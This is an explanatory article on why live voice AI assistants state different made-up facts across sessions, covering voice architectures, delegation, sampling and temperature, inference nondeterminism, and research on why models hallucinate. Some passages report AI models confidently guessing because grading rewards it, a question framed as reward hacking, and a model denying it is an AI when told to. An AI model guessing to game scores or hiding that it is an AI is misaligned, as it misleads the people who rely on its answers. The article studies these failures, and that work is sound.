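# Invented details in real-time voice AI: why they change between sessions and how to test what the model knows

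## How a live voice model produces an answer

A live voice model is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation in real time, answering quickly enough that the exchange feels like a phone call. Businesses use these models to take reservations and handle customer support. More than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Like text chatbots, live voice models sometimes get small facts wrong, and the error can change when somebody hangs up and asks again.

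Suppose the Tilbrook Museum, a small, imaginary local museum, opened in 1974. A caller asks a voice assistant for the opening year on three separate calls and hears 1972, then 1968, then 1979, each in the same even tone with no hint of doubt. The caller can tell that at least two of the answers are wrong, but not why they differ or whether the right year is anywhere in the system.

Each of those calls was a separate session, meaning one connection to a live voice model with its own instructions and conversation history. What happened inside each session depends on how the company built the system.

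### From microphone to loudspeaker

The oldest design is a cascade, a chain of speech recognition, a text model and voice synthesis. The recogniser turns the caller's speech into the words "When did the Tilbrook Museum open?" A large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, takes those words and generates "It opened in 1972." The synthesiser then reads the sentence aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI acknowledges that information could get lost between the models and that replies were slow. The year comes from the text model, which receives only the recogniser's transcript, so if the transcript says "Millbrook", the caller gets an answer about Millbrook. Because the components pass text to each other, a developer who keeps logs can check whether a wrong year was already in the text sent to the synthesiser.

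A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without separate transcription and voice-synthesis programs. OpenAI sells developers access to such models, including GPT-Realtime-2 and the newer GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Realtime conversations*, that skipping the text steps reduces delay and lets the model use more of the caller's tone and inflection. The museum question goes in as sound, and the same network that processes the caller's accent also produces the year in the answer.

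Many speech-to-speech systems still work in turns. A small program called a turn detector estimates when the caller has finished, and the large model starts only after the detector fires. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the detector cuts the caller off if it fires too soon and makes the reply feel sluggish if it fires too late. A caller who pauses after "When did the Tilbrook" may therefore get an answer based on only half the question.

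Google's current system also handles audio directly. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced it on 15 September 2026, and it is the most recent Live entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, Gemini 3.8 Live interleaves reasoning with its speech, while Extended Thinking reasons in the background at a depth the developer sets to low, medium or high. Both can run tools, such as a web search, while talking. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that they can acknowledge a request with early cues such as "let me check that".

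A product's label doesn't reliably indicate its design. The voice company ElevenLabs launched Eleven Realtime on 20 October 2026. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) describes it as "a new class of Speech to Speech models", but a heading in the same announcement reads "Built on cascaded architecture", which would make it a cascade in the sense used above.

GPT-Live-1 is a third design. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026 and opened it to developers on 10 September, when it published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The model is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. It has no separate turn detector in the audio path. Many times per second, the model itself chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It may murmur "mhmm" before the caller has finished saying the museum's name. After the caller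 asks the question, GPT-Live-1 can answer directly or use delegation, handing reasoning, search or tool use to another model while it keeps talking.

### Which model supplies the year

GPT-Live-1 either produces the year itself, drawing on its training and the current conversation, or delegates to a second model, the backend, which works out the answer for GPT-Live-1 to speak.

In ChatGPT, the backend depends on a setting. At launch, OpenAI paired the instant version of GPT-Live-1, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, with GPT-5.5 Instant. The Medium and High settings used GPT-5.5 Thinking, which reasons for longer. OpenAI also promised to keep replacing the backend as it released newer models, so the same question asked in July and in December may have reached different backends. Developers who build their own voice agents can choose GPT-6 Astra, a lighter model such as GPT-6 Luna, or a model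 from another company as the backend.

The difference matters for facts because the voice model is the less capable of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1 as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several intelligence evaluations. The card's safety results are for GPT-Live-1 with delegation available, to match how people use it, so they reflect both models together and don't show how reliable GPT-Live-1 is when it answers alone.

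GPT-Live-1 starts a handover by generating a special marker in its output. In OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, the company recommends that developers write rules for when this should happen:

- Hand over when the request needs one of the backend's listed capabilities or careful reasoning, or when a correction changes work already under way.
- Answer directly when the conversation, or a result that is still current, already holds the answer.
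- Ask the caller first when the request is unclear.
- Do not guess the result while waiting for the backend.

The museum question fits these rules badly because it is short and needs no careful reasoning, but its answer is not in the conversation. GPT-Live-1 will probably hand the question over if the developer has listed web search as a capability, but may well answer by itself if the list covers only bookings. Because the marker is generated like any other output, three sessions may not treat the question alike. The year could come from GPT-Live-1 in one call and from the backend in the next. The caller would have trouble telling which, since OpenAI warns that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any backend work has begun.

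Uberti and Malkani explain that when a ChatGPT call starts, the server opens a session for the backend model and loads the initial conversation into it, so that this doesn't take time later. Once a question is delegated, the next steps depend on which mode the developer chose. In the simpler mode, GPT-Live supplies the conversation context and OpenAI's servers run the exchange. In the other, the developer's own software does the work. The notice it receives doesn't include the wording of the request, so it has to reconstruct the question from transcripts, which OpenAI warns in its delegation guide may contain mistakes. The software then sends its answer back as text, which GPT-Live-1 paraphrases, as OpenAI trained it to do.

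A delegated question can therefore involve conversions much like those in a cascade, from speech to text on the way to the backend and from text to speech on the way back. The conversation continues in the meantime, and OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* notes that the model may respond before it has used all of the added text. The backend can therefore return the correct year without the caller hearing it.

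### Tokens and the answer distribution

Language models build their output from tokens, which are small units drawn from a fixed list. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In audio, it can stand for a short stretch of sound. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that came before: the instructions, the conversation and the answer so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. If c stands for everything that came before the answer, the probability of a whole answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product:

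P(t₁ … tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A model might say, "It opened in nineteen seventy-two." Once it has generated "nineteen," nearly every year outside the twentieth century is ruled out, and after "seventy" only ten years remain. It then continues the reply from that year as it would from any other text. The model could also generate "I'm not sure," but if that continuation has a low probability, it will usually produce a specific year even when no single year is much more likely than the others.

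Many different sentences can state the same year, so the probability that a model answers 1972 is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that give 1972. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities of all the model's possible answers to one question under fixed conditions. For the Tilbrook Museum, it might be 40% for 1972, 25% for 1968, 20% for 1979 and 15% for the correct year, 1974 (these figures are made up for illustration). A setting called temperature controls how spread out the random choice is.

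Fixed conditions are hard to achieve in voice because the sound must stay the same, as well as the model version, instructions, history and tools. Nobody says a sentence twice in exactly the same way, so the caller's three questions were three slightly different inputs. A tester can remove that difference by playing the same recording each time.

Delegation adds another layer. Suppose GPT-Live-1 hands the museum question over with probability d and repeats the backend's year unchanged. The chance that the caller hears a given year is then

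P(year) = d × P_backend(year) + (1 − d) × P_voice(year)

If d is one half, and the backend gives 1974 in 95% of cases against 15% for GPT-Live-1 alone, the caller hears the right year 55% of the time. Neither model gives the right year at that rate on its own. The 55% reflects how often the handover takes place as much as what either model learned, so it doesn't show a developer that "the model" half knows the date.

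### What a fresh session keeps and loses

A new session keeps the trained network and anything the application supplies again at the start, such as the instructions, the voice and the list of tools, but it loses the conversation. According to OpenAI, the history in GPT-Live is empty by default, though a developer can load up to 128 earlier text messages totaling at most 8,192 tokens. If the caller mentioned during the first call that a plaque by the door shows 1974, the second call starts without that clue.

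The wrong answer also disappears when the session ends. Within a session, an answer of 1972 becomes part of the context, and the model will often repeat it when asked again for that reason alone. Asking once in each of three calls is therefore a better test of what the model knows than asking three times in one call.

Some sessions that look new contain earlier context. ChatGPT Voice supports memory, which can carry information from one conversation into another, so a new chat in the app may not start clean. Developers can also create a fork, a new session that begins from a saved earlier one. OpenAI recommends forks for running the same test several times from the same point, but every fork includes whatever the caller and the model said before that point. Google lets developers restore earlier context in Gemini, either turn by turn or as a single summary. With the Realtime models, a developer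 can request a response with an empty input, which removes the existing context without ending the session.

The information available to the model can also change within one long session. GPT-Live's context window, the amount of material the model can take into account at once, holds 128,000 tokens by default, including audio tokens that never appear in the transcript. When a conversation fills more than 90% of the window, the system starts a replacement voice engine inside the same session. The replacement receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, consisting of recent messages and, where one exists, a summary of older ones. It may therefore lack a date that the caller gave early in a long call. Uberti says in an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* that sessions can also move to another server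 when the first one is being emptied, but in that case the context moves with them.

### What counts as an invented detail

An invented detail is a specific claim, such as a date, name or price, that the model states as fact without support from its training, the conversation or a tool result. An invented detail can still be true. If a model with no information about the Tilbrook Museum says 1974 and happens to be right, the year is still invented.

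Other errors can sound much the same over the phone:

- An admitted guess carries its own warning. "Probably the early seventies, but I'm not certain" may be wrong, but the model has not stated it as fact.
- After a misheard question, the caller may get the correct opening year of the Millbrook Museum. The model had support for its answer, only to a different question.
- An error copied from a tool starts outside the model. If the museum's own web page gives 1972 by mistake and the model repeats it, the page needs correcting.

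A caller can hear when the model admits it is guessing. Distinguishing a misheard question or a bad tool result from an invented detail requires the recording, the text that reached the answering model (if there was any) and the tool's output. A wrong year that the model learned from a mistaken document in training is harder to identify. Strictly speaking, it is a learned error rather than an invention because it has a source, but the two look identical from outside.

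### The patterns that repeated calls can show

When someone asks the same question in several fresh sessions and at least one answer is wrong, the answers follow one of three patterns. The table gives an example of each for three calls to the Tilbrook assistant. The last column shows how often each pattern would occur if every call drew independently from the made-up distribution above.

| Pattern | Example | Chance in three calls |
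|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer each time | 1972, 1972, 1972 | 9% |
| Different wrong answers | 1972, 1968, 1979 | 53% |
| A mixture of right and wrong | 1974, 1968, 1972 | 38% |

In the remaining 0.3% of cases, all three answers are right. The same unchanged model can produce any of these patterns, and three calls are too few to show which is typical. The pattern starts to become informative with many more calls, because a model that answers 1972 in all forty calls is in a different state from one whose answers range over a decade.

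There are four main explanations for a wrong year that changes between calls:

- Random sampling: the system picks among several years that the model rates as possible, and the pick falls differently each time.
- A fact never learned: training left no usable record of the opening year in the network, so the model produces a year that merely fits the sentence.
- A fact stored but not recalled: the model can reproduce 1974 in a context like the one it was trained on, but the caller's question does not bring it out.
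- Losses in the speech channel: the museum's name or the year gets distorted between sound and model, or the model answers less accurately because the question arrived as speech.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same call. Sampling can change the year only when the model's probability is spread over several years. A missing fact, a failed recall or a garbled name could each cause that spread.

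## The view that the variation is random sampling

The simplest explanation for three different opening years is chance. The assistant draws each answer at random from a distribution of possible answers, so a second call can produce a different year even when the model, the instructions and the recording of the question are the same.

Random sampling is a normal part of how these systems work, so it can explain the variation without a fault or a hidden change. On this view, the details that change should be those for which the model spreads probability over several answers. An assistant could therefore name the museum's town correctly on every call and still give three different opening years. The view also fits the assistant's even tone, since drawing an unlikely year doesn't in itself make the assistant sound doubtful.

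### How often two sessions agree

Suppose a caller asks which day of the week the Tilbrook Museum closes, and the model gives Monday a probability of 0.40, Tuesday 0.35 and Sunday 0.25. Two fresh sessions agree if both draw Monday, both draw Tuesday or both draw Sunday. The chance of that is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345

So the two calls agree 34.5% of the time. If the caller asks who wrote *Hamlet* instead, the model might give Shakespeare a probability of 0.98 and two other playwrights 0.01 each. The same sum is then 0.9606, so two calls agree about 96% of the time.

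Sampling can cause errors as well as variation. If the museum closes on Mondays, the model's top choice is right, but sampling gives 60% of callers a wrong day. If it closes on Tuesdays, the top choice is wrong, and sampling gives 35% of callers the right day, whereas without it every caller would have heard Monday.

### What temperature changes

Before each draw, the system turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

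pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every possible next token. At T = 1 this gives the model's own probabilities, pᵢ. Any other temperature has the effect of raising those to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they add up to one:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the closing day, the squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and dividing each by their total of 0.345 gives roughly 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. Two sessions now agree 37% of the time, up only slightly from 34.5%. For the author of *Hamlet*, agreement rises from 96% to 99.96%. A moderately lower temperature therefore does little to steady the answers that vary most. To make the closing-day answer as consistent as the *Hamlet* answer was at a temperature of 1, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.03.

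At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Every caller then hears Monday, which makes the answer consistent but no more likely to be true. With the made-up distribution for the opening year, a greedy system that always chose the most likely year would say 1972 on every call, even to the 15% of callers who hear the correct year, 1974, with random sampling.

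(A day of the week can be a single token, so the arithmetic above is exact for it. A spoken year takes several tokens, and temperature acts on each of them in turn.)

### What live services let developers set

Temperature is one of three common sampling settings. The other two, top-K and top-P, exclude the least likely tokens, as Google explains in its guide to model parameters. Top-K keeps only the K most probable tokens. Top-P keeps tokens, from most to least probable, until their probabilities add up to P. With top-K set to 2, the closing-day model would exclude Sunday and produce Monday 53% of the time and Tuesday 47%.

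Developers of live voice agents mostly can't use any of them now. OpenAI removed the temperature setting from the Realtime API, its interface for speech-to-speech models, when the API left beta in 2025. Bakkum (2025) wrote in *Developer notes on the Realtime API* that the beta accepted only values from 0.6 to 1.2, with a default of 0.8. Under the formula above, going from the lowest value to the highest would lower agreement on the closing day only from about 36% to 34%. This is a rough guide at best, because Bakkum also warned that temperature behaves differently in these models. Low settings had not made the audio responses the same every time, and high settings produced strange sounds.

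The current reference for OpenAI's *Realtime* interface lists no temperature, top-P or seed (a number that would fix the sequence of random draws) among the session settings. Developers can choose how much effort the newer models put into reasoning, but that is a separate setting from sampling. The settings OpenAI lists for GPT-Live sessions don't include a sampling control either.

Google's *LiveGenerationConfig* page, which documents the settings for live sessions, also marks temperature, top-P and top-K as unsupported in Gemini 3.x and later models. In its parameter guide, Google suggests writing explicit rules into the instructions to make responses more deterministic. Even where temperature did work, Google's *LiveGenerationConfig interface* page described responses at zero as only "mostly deterministic".

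Reports on developer forums complicate this a little, though they are anecdotes and nobody has counted how often the problems occur. *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview stalls at low temperature (0.0, 0.1)* describes a Gemini live model that often finished its reply and then sent 10 to 40 seconds of near-silence. The problem disappeared at temperatures of 0.5 and above. If the report is right, temperature affected a model that Google's documentation says does not support the setting. In *Realtime API 1.5*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that gpt-audio-1.5, an audio model outside the live interface, could also start generating silence at temperature zero. A plausible reason is that silence is most likely to be followed by more silence, so a system that always picks the most likely token gets stuck.

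Developers in the same thread said the assistant's tone changed from call to call even when they kept the same voice setting. Sampling could explain this too, since audio tokens encode delivery as well as words.

Developers still have some control over sampling when a separate text model supplies the answer, as in a cascade or when their own software handles GPT-Live's delegated questions. They can then choose a text model that accepts a temperature setting, though not all do. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says the model ignores custom values.

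### Why identical requests can differ without sampling

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time for the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it calculates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers to score each token, and adding them in a different order gives very slightly different scores.

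The same request can get slightly different scores at a quiet moment and at a busy one. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs split their sums differently for large and small batches. A caller can't control how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found this incomplete, because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

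To measure the effect, the team asked Qwen3-235B, a large text model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, 11 May 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the team switched to programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

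The two birthplaces don't contradict each other, because Queens is part of New York City. No text made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two runs would match word for word less than 8% of the time. Yet every run gave the same birth date. Counting different wordings therefore greatly overstates how often the facts change. Measures such as semantic entropy address this problem by comparing meanings.

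Rounding normally changes the top choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely, so it wouldn't make a greedy system switch between Monday at 0.40 and Tuesday at 0.35. But small differences can grow when a model reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change a text model's responses, and that in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. A voice model that delegates to a reasoning backend could have the same problem.

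Engineers can remove the batch effect, but this slows the model down. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation of the same idea in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

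These experiments all used text models. The same rounding probably occurs in live voice services, which also share hardware between many users, but it is unlikely to explain much of the variation callers hear. If a live model already draws its answers at random, a tiny change to a probability of 0.40 has almost no effect on how often it gives each answer.

### Differences that callers cannot see

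Two calls that look the same to the caller can give the model different input. Suppose half of all calls use a version of the instructions that always makes the model answer 1972, and the other half use a version that always makes it answer 1968. Two calls picked at random will disagree half the time, even though sampling adds no variation.

Instructions can change without the caller or even the developer noticing. If a developer leaves the instructions blank in the Realtime API, OpenAI's server fills in its own defaults. The developer can read these in the message that opens the session. Developers can also store a prompt on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by ID. According to Bakkum's notes, fixing the version is optional, so a colleague's edit to the stored prompt could affect the next call without any change to the application. The prompt may also contain variables, such as the caller's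 city.

A small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) says that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" in one instruction improved how a model handled noisy speech. *REALITYTEST* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested whether AI models admit to being AI when asked. Claude Opus 4.6, answering in text with no role to play, did so close to 90% of the time. Adding one sentence telling it never to say it was AI reduced that to below 5%.

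ChatGPT's memory is another hidden input, and so is the history within a long call. When a Realtime session reaches its limit, the service drops the oldest messages without summarizing them. Developers can set it to cut a fifth of the window at once. The service may also discard some of the caller's audio once it has a transcript. OpenAI warns that a separate model makes these transcripts and that they may differ from what the voice model understood. The voice model could therefore hear a museum name correctly but later have only an incorrect transcript of it. Lost history doesn't affect the first question in a new session.

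The model itself may also change. OpenAI offers some voice models under both a general name and a dated one, such as gpt-realtime and gpt-realtime-2025-08-28, and a general name can come to refer to a newer version. Both names are due to stop working on 20 January 2027, so anyone still using them will have to switch. In the title of one thread on Google's forum, *Live API discontinuation for gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview*, a developer complains of "higher hallucinations" around the retirement of a live model. This is also an anecdote, and the title doesn't show whether the model had changed or the developer had noticed more errors.

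The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In *REALITYTEST*, the way people asked accounted for 37% of the variation in whether speech models disclosed that they were AI, compared with 10% for the choice of model.

Random sampling and a hidden change should produce different patterns over many calls. If sampling is the only cause, the share of callers who hear 1972 stays roughly steady from week to week. A new prompt or model version can shift that share, and the shift should begin when the change takes effect.

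### How much answers vary when the request stays the same

*REALITYTEST* also gives some idea of how much variation remains when the visible conditions are fixed. The team tested each model five times on each combination of question, scenario and language. The scenarios gave the model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and the questions were direct, such as "Are you an AI?" Another model then graded whether each reply clearly disclosed that the speaker was AI.

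For each set of five runs, the researchers recorded the share that fell on the more common side. Across all sets, this share averaged 92.9% in speech and 94.5% in text for Gemini 3 Flash, and 96.1% in speech and 96.9% in text for Voxtral Small, a model from the French company Mistral.

Those percentages look higher than the agreement figures worked out above partly because they measure the share of runs that gave the more common grade, not how often two runs agree. With two possible grades and five runs, that share is always at least 60%, and grading by coin toss would average about 69%. For a fairer comparison, the last two columns of the table use the published splits to estimate how often two runs agree, for the four models that the team tested in both forms. Of the ten pairs in five runs, all ten agree if the runs are unanimous, six agree after a four-to-one split, and four agree after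 a three-to-two split.

| Model | Average majority, speech | Average majority, text | Two runs agree, speech | Two runs agree, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small | 96.1% | 96.9% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 94.5% | 88% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | 93.7% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 92.1% | 85% | 87% |

Consistency varied more than the averages show. In speech, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same kind of answer all five times in 74% of the sets, but split three to two in 10%. This is what we would expect under the sampling view: most answers hold steady, and a minority change often because no one kind of answer is much more likely than the others. But some of the disagreement may come from the grading model, which was highly consistent on 291 of the 305 replies that the team had it grade five times each.

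All four models were slightly less consistent in speech than in text. The spoken and written questions came from different people and were worded differently, so the gap may have nothing to do with sound.

These results are only a loose guide to invented details in live calls. *REALITYTEST* measured answers about being an AI, not facts about the world. Answers about an opening year can vary much more, because the year could be any of a hundred, while a model either discloses that it is AI or doesn't. The speech tests also sent recorded questions as ordinary requests, through testing software called Inspect, rather than in live sessions.

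### Why the model had no firm preference

The main objection to the sampling view is that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. It explains why one caller hears 1972 and the next hears 1968, but not why the model gave 1972 a probability of 40% and the correct year only 15%.

An assistant that invents a different detail in each session will almost certainly still say on every call that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The sampling method and temperature are the same for both answers, so they can't explain why only the invented detail changes.

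A defender of the view could reply that a model with little to go on can reasonably spread its probability over many years. Small museums have opened at many different times, and putting all the probability on one year would make the guess look more certain than it is. But this doesn't explain why the model had so little to go on, or why it failed to use what it had, before the system drew the first token of the opening year.

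## The view that the model never learned the fact

A model has little information to draw on if its training left no usable record of the fact. A local newspaper may have mentioned the Tilbrook Museum's opening year once, and the model retained nothing of it. The training data may not have included the year at all, or the museum may have opened after the company finished collecting the data. The model would still have learned enough about small museums in general to make 1968 more likely than 1750, but not enough to favor 1974 over 1972.

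This view explains the contrast that sampling alone could not. A huge number of texts date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989, but few or none give a date for the museum's opening.

Text models also change their answers about little-documented facts. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

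### Why true training data can still lead to false answers

Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI. The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. They show that even if every statement in the collection is true, a model fitted well to it will still produce false statements.

The proof connects producing true statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random false ones. To sort the pile, count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The model's error rate when it generates statements then satisfies

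error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, which include "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, a calibrated language model's probabilities match the training text.

Suppose a model knows nothing about the Tilbrook Museum and gives each of 100 possible years a probability of 1%. There are 99 wrong years, so the threshold is 1/99, just over 1%. The model therefore rejects every statement, including all the true ones, and gets half the pile wrong. With two valid responses, the right year and "I don't know", |V|/|E| is about 2%, and δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 98%. The actual rate is 99%, because the model picks the right year once in 100 tries.

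### Facts that appear only once

To apply this to real training data, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from a pattern. They use the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements about museum opening years. Five concern museum A, three concern museum B, and museums C and D get one each. The statements about C and D are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. The chance that the next such statement concerns a museum missing from the data is also about 20%, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess the opening years of those missing museums.

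The facts that appear only once in the data matter because they are used to estimate how many facts don't appear at all. That estimate would stay the same even if a model memorized the years for C and D perfectly. So the result doesn't imply that a model must get a fact wrong because it appeared only once.

For N training statements, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

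error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. Ten statements are far too few for the bound to be of any use, because the third term alone comes to about 15. With 100 million statements about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, it becomes

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

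A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that such a model need not do much worse than the singleton rate, which is 20% here. Both figures weight questions by how often they come up in training, so callers who mostly ask about obscure museums would hear more errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had already proved a simpler version without questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, tested the relationship in simulations. The rate of invented facts rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the inventions. This fits the formula, in which a larger δ lowers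 the minimum error rate.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that facts are random and independent, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the training data contain no errors. Museum opening years are not quite random, since a name like "Jubilee Museum" can help a model guess the year, but errors in real training data would probably make a model less accurate.

For voice, the assumption about calibration matters most. If 90% of the training examples give a date, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9, so the bound sets no minimum for its errors, and it makes none. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can push it away. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. They conclude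 that invented answers are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. Companies train live voice models well beyond that stage, so the bound explains the source of the pressure to invent but doesn't determine how often a voice assistant must do so.

The singleton argument also doesn't explain some errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, discusses invented references to books and articles. Real publications usually appear in many places, such as personal web pages and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

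Answers can vary even when no fact is missing. When the 2025 team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word in the question was all it needed to get the right answer, 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Why the model doesn't say it doesn't know

A missing fact explains why the model can't give the right year, but not why it gives a year at all, which the second half of the argument addresses. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 15% chance of being right therefore scores 0.15 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so "I don't know" would score higher.

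Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. In their *Nature* paper, they show how this affects a ranking by running two OpenAI text models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna served as vice president.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
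|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

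In another experiment, four leading text models answered each question twice, and the system withheld the answer if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42% of questions, and the published scores imply that wrong ones fell from about 44% to 14%. Wrong answers were therefore much less stable than right ones, as we would expect if the model had never learned the facts. But the wrong answers to that remaining 14% of questions were consistent enough to pass the check.

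Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model in each question how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The argument is weakest where it links tests to model behavior. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that tests do not directly cause invented answers. The claim is instead that companies choose data, designs and finished models with these scores in mind. That is plausible, but the experiments only prompt existing models, so they can't show how much less a model would guess if its developers had used different scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related limitation that the analysis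 names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure real things with questions that have no answer, since a model may be equally unable to answer both but the honest response to each is different.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that pretraining penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave the actual next token, rather than marking guesses right or wrong. This is true, but the argument about grading concerns the later stages of training. Human raters may add to the pressure to guess in those stages. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

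Live speech may strengthen the habit, since a long silence on the phone sounds like a fault. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 12 voice systems. GPT-realtime and Gemini 2.5 Flash's audio model gave a final answer more often than average, and tended to finish fluently even when wrong. Lin and colleagues attribute this to pressure to keep the conversation flowing, but did not test that cause separately.

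### The older model behind ChatGPT's voice

A voice assistant may also lack a fact because its model is older than the customer assumes. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, voice mode answered April 2024. Models can be wrong about their own cutoffs, but this date fits Willison's description of the model as GPT-4o-era.

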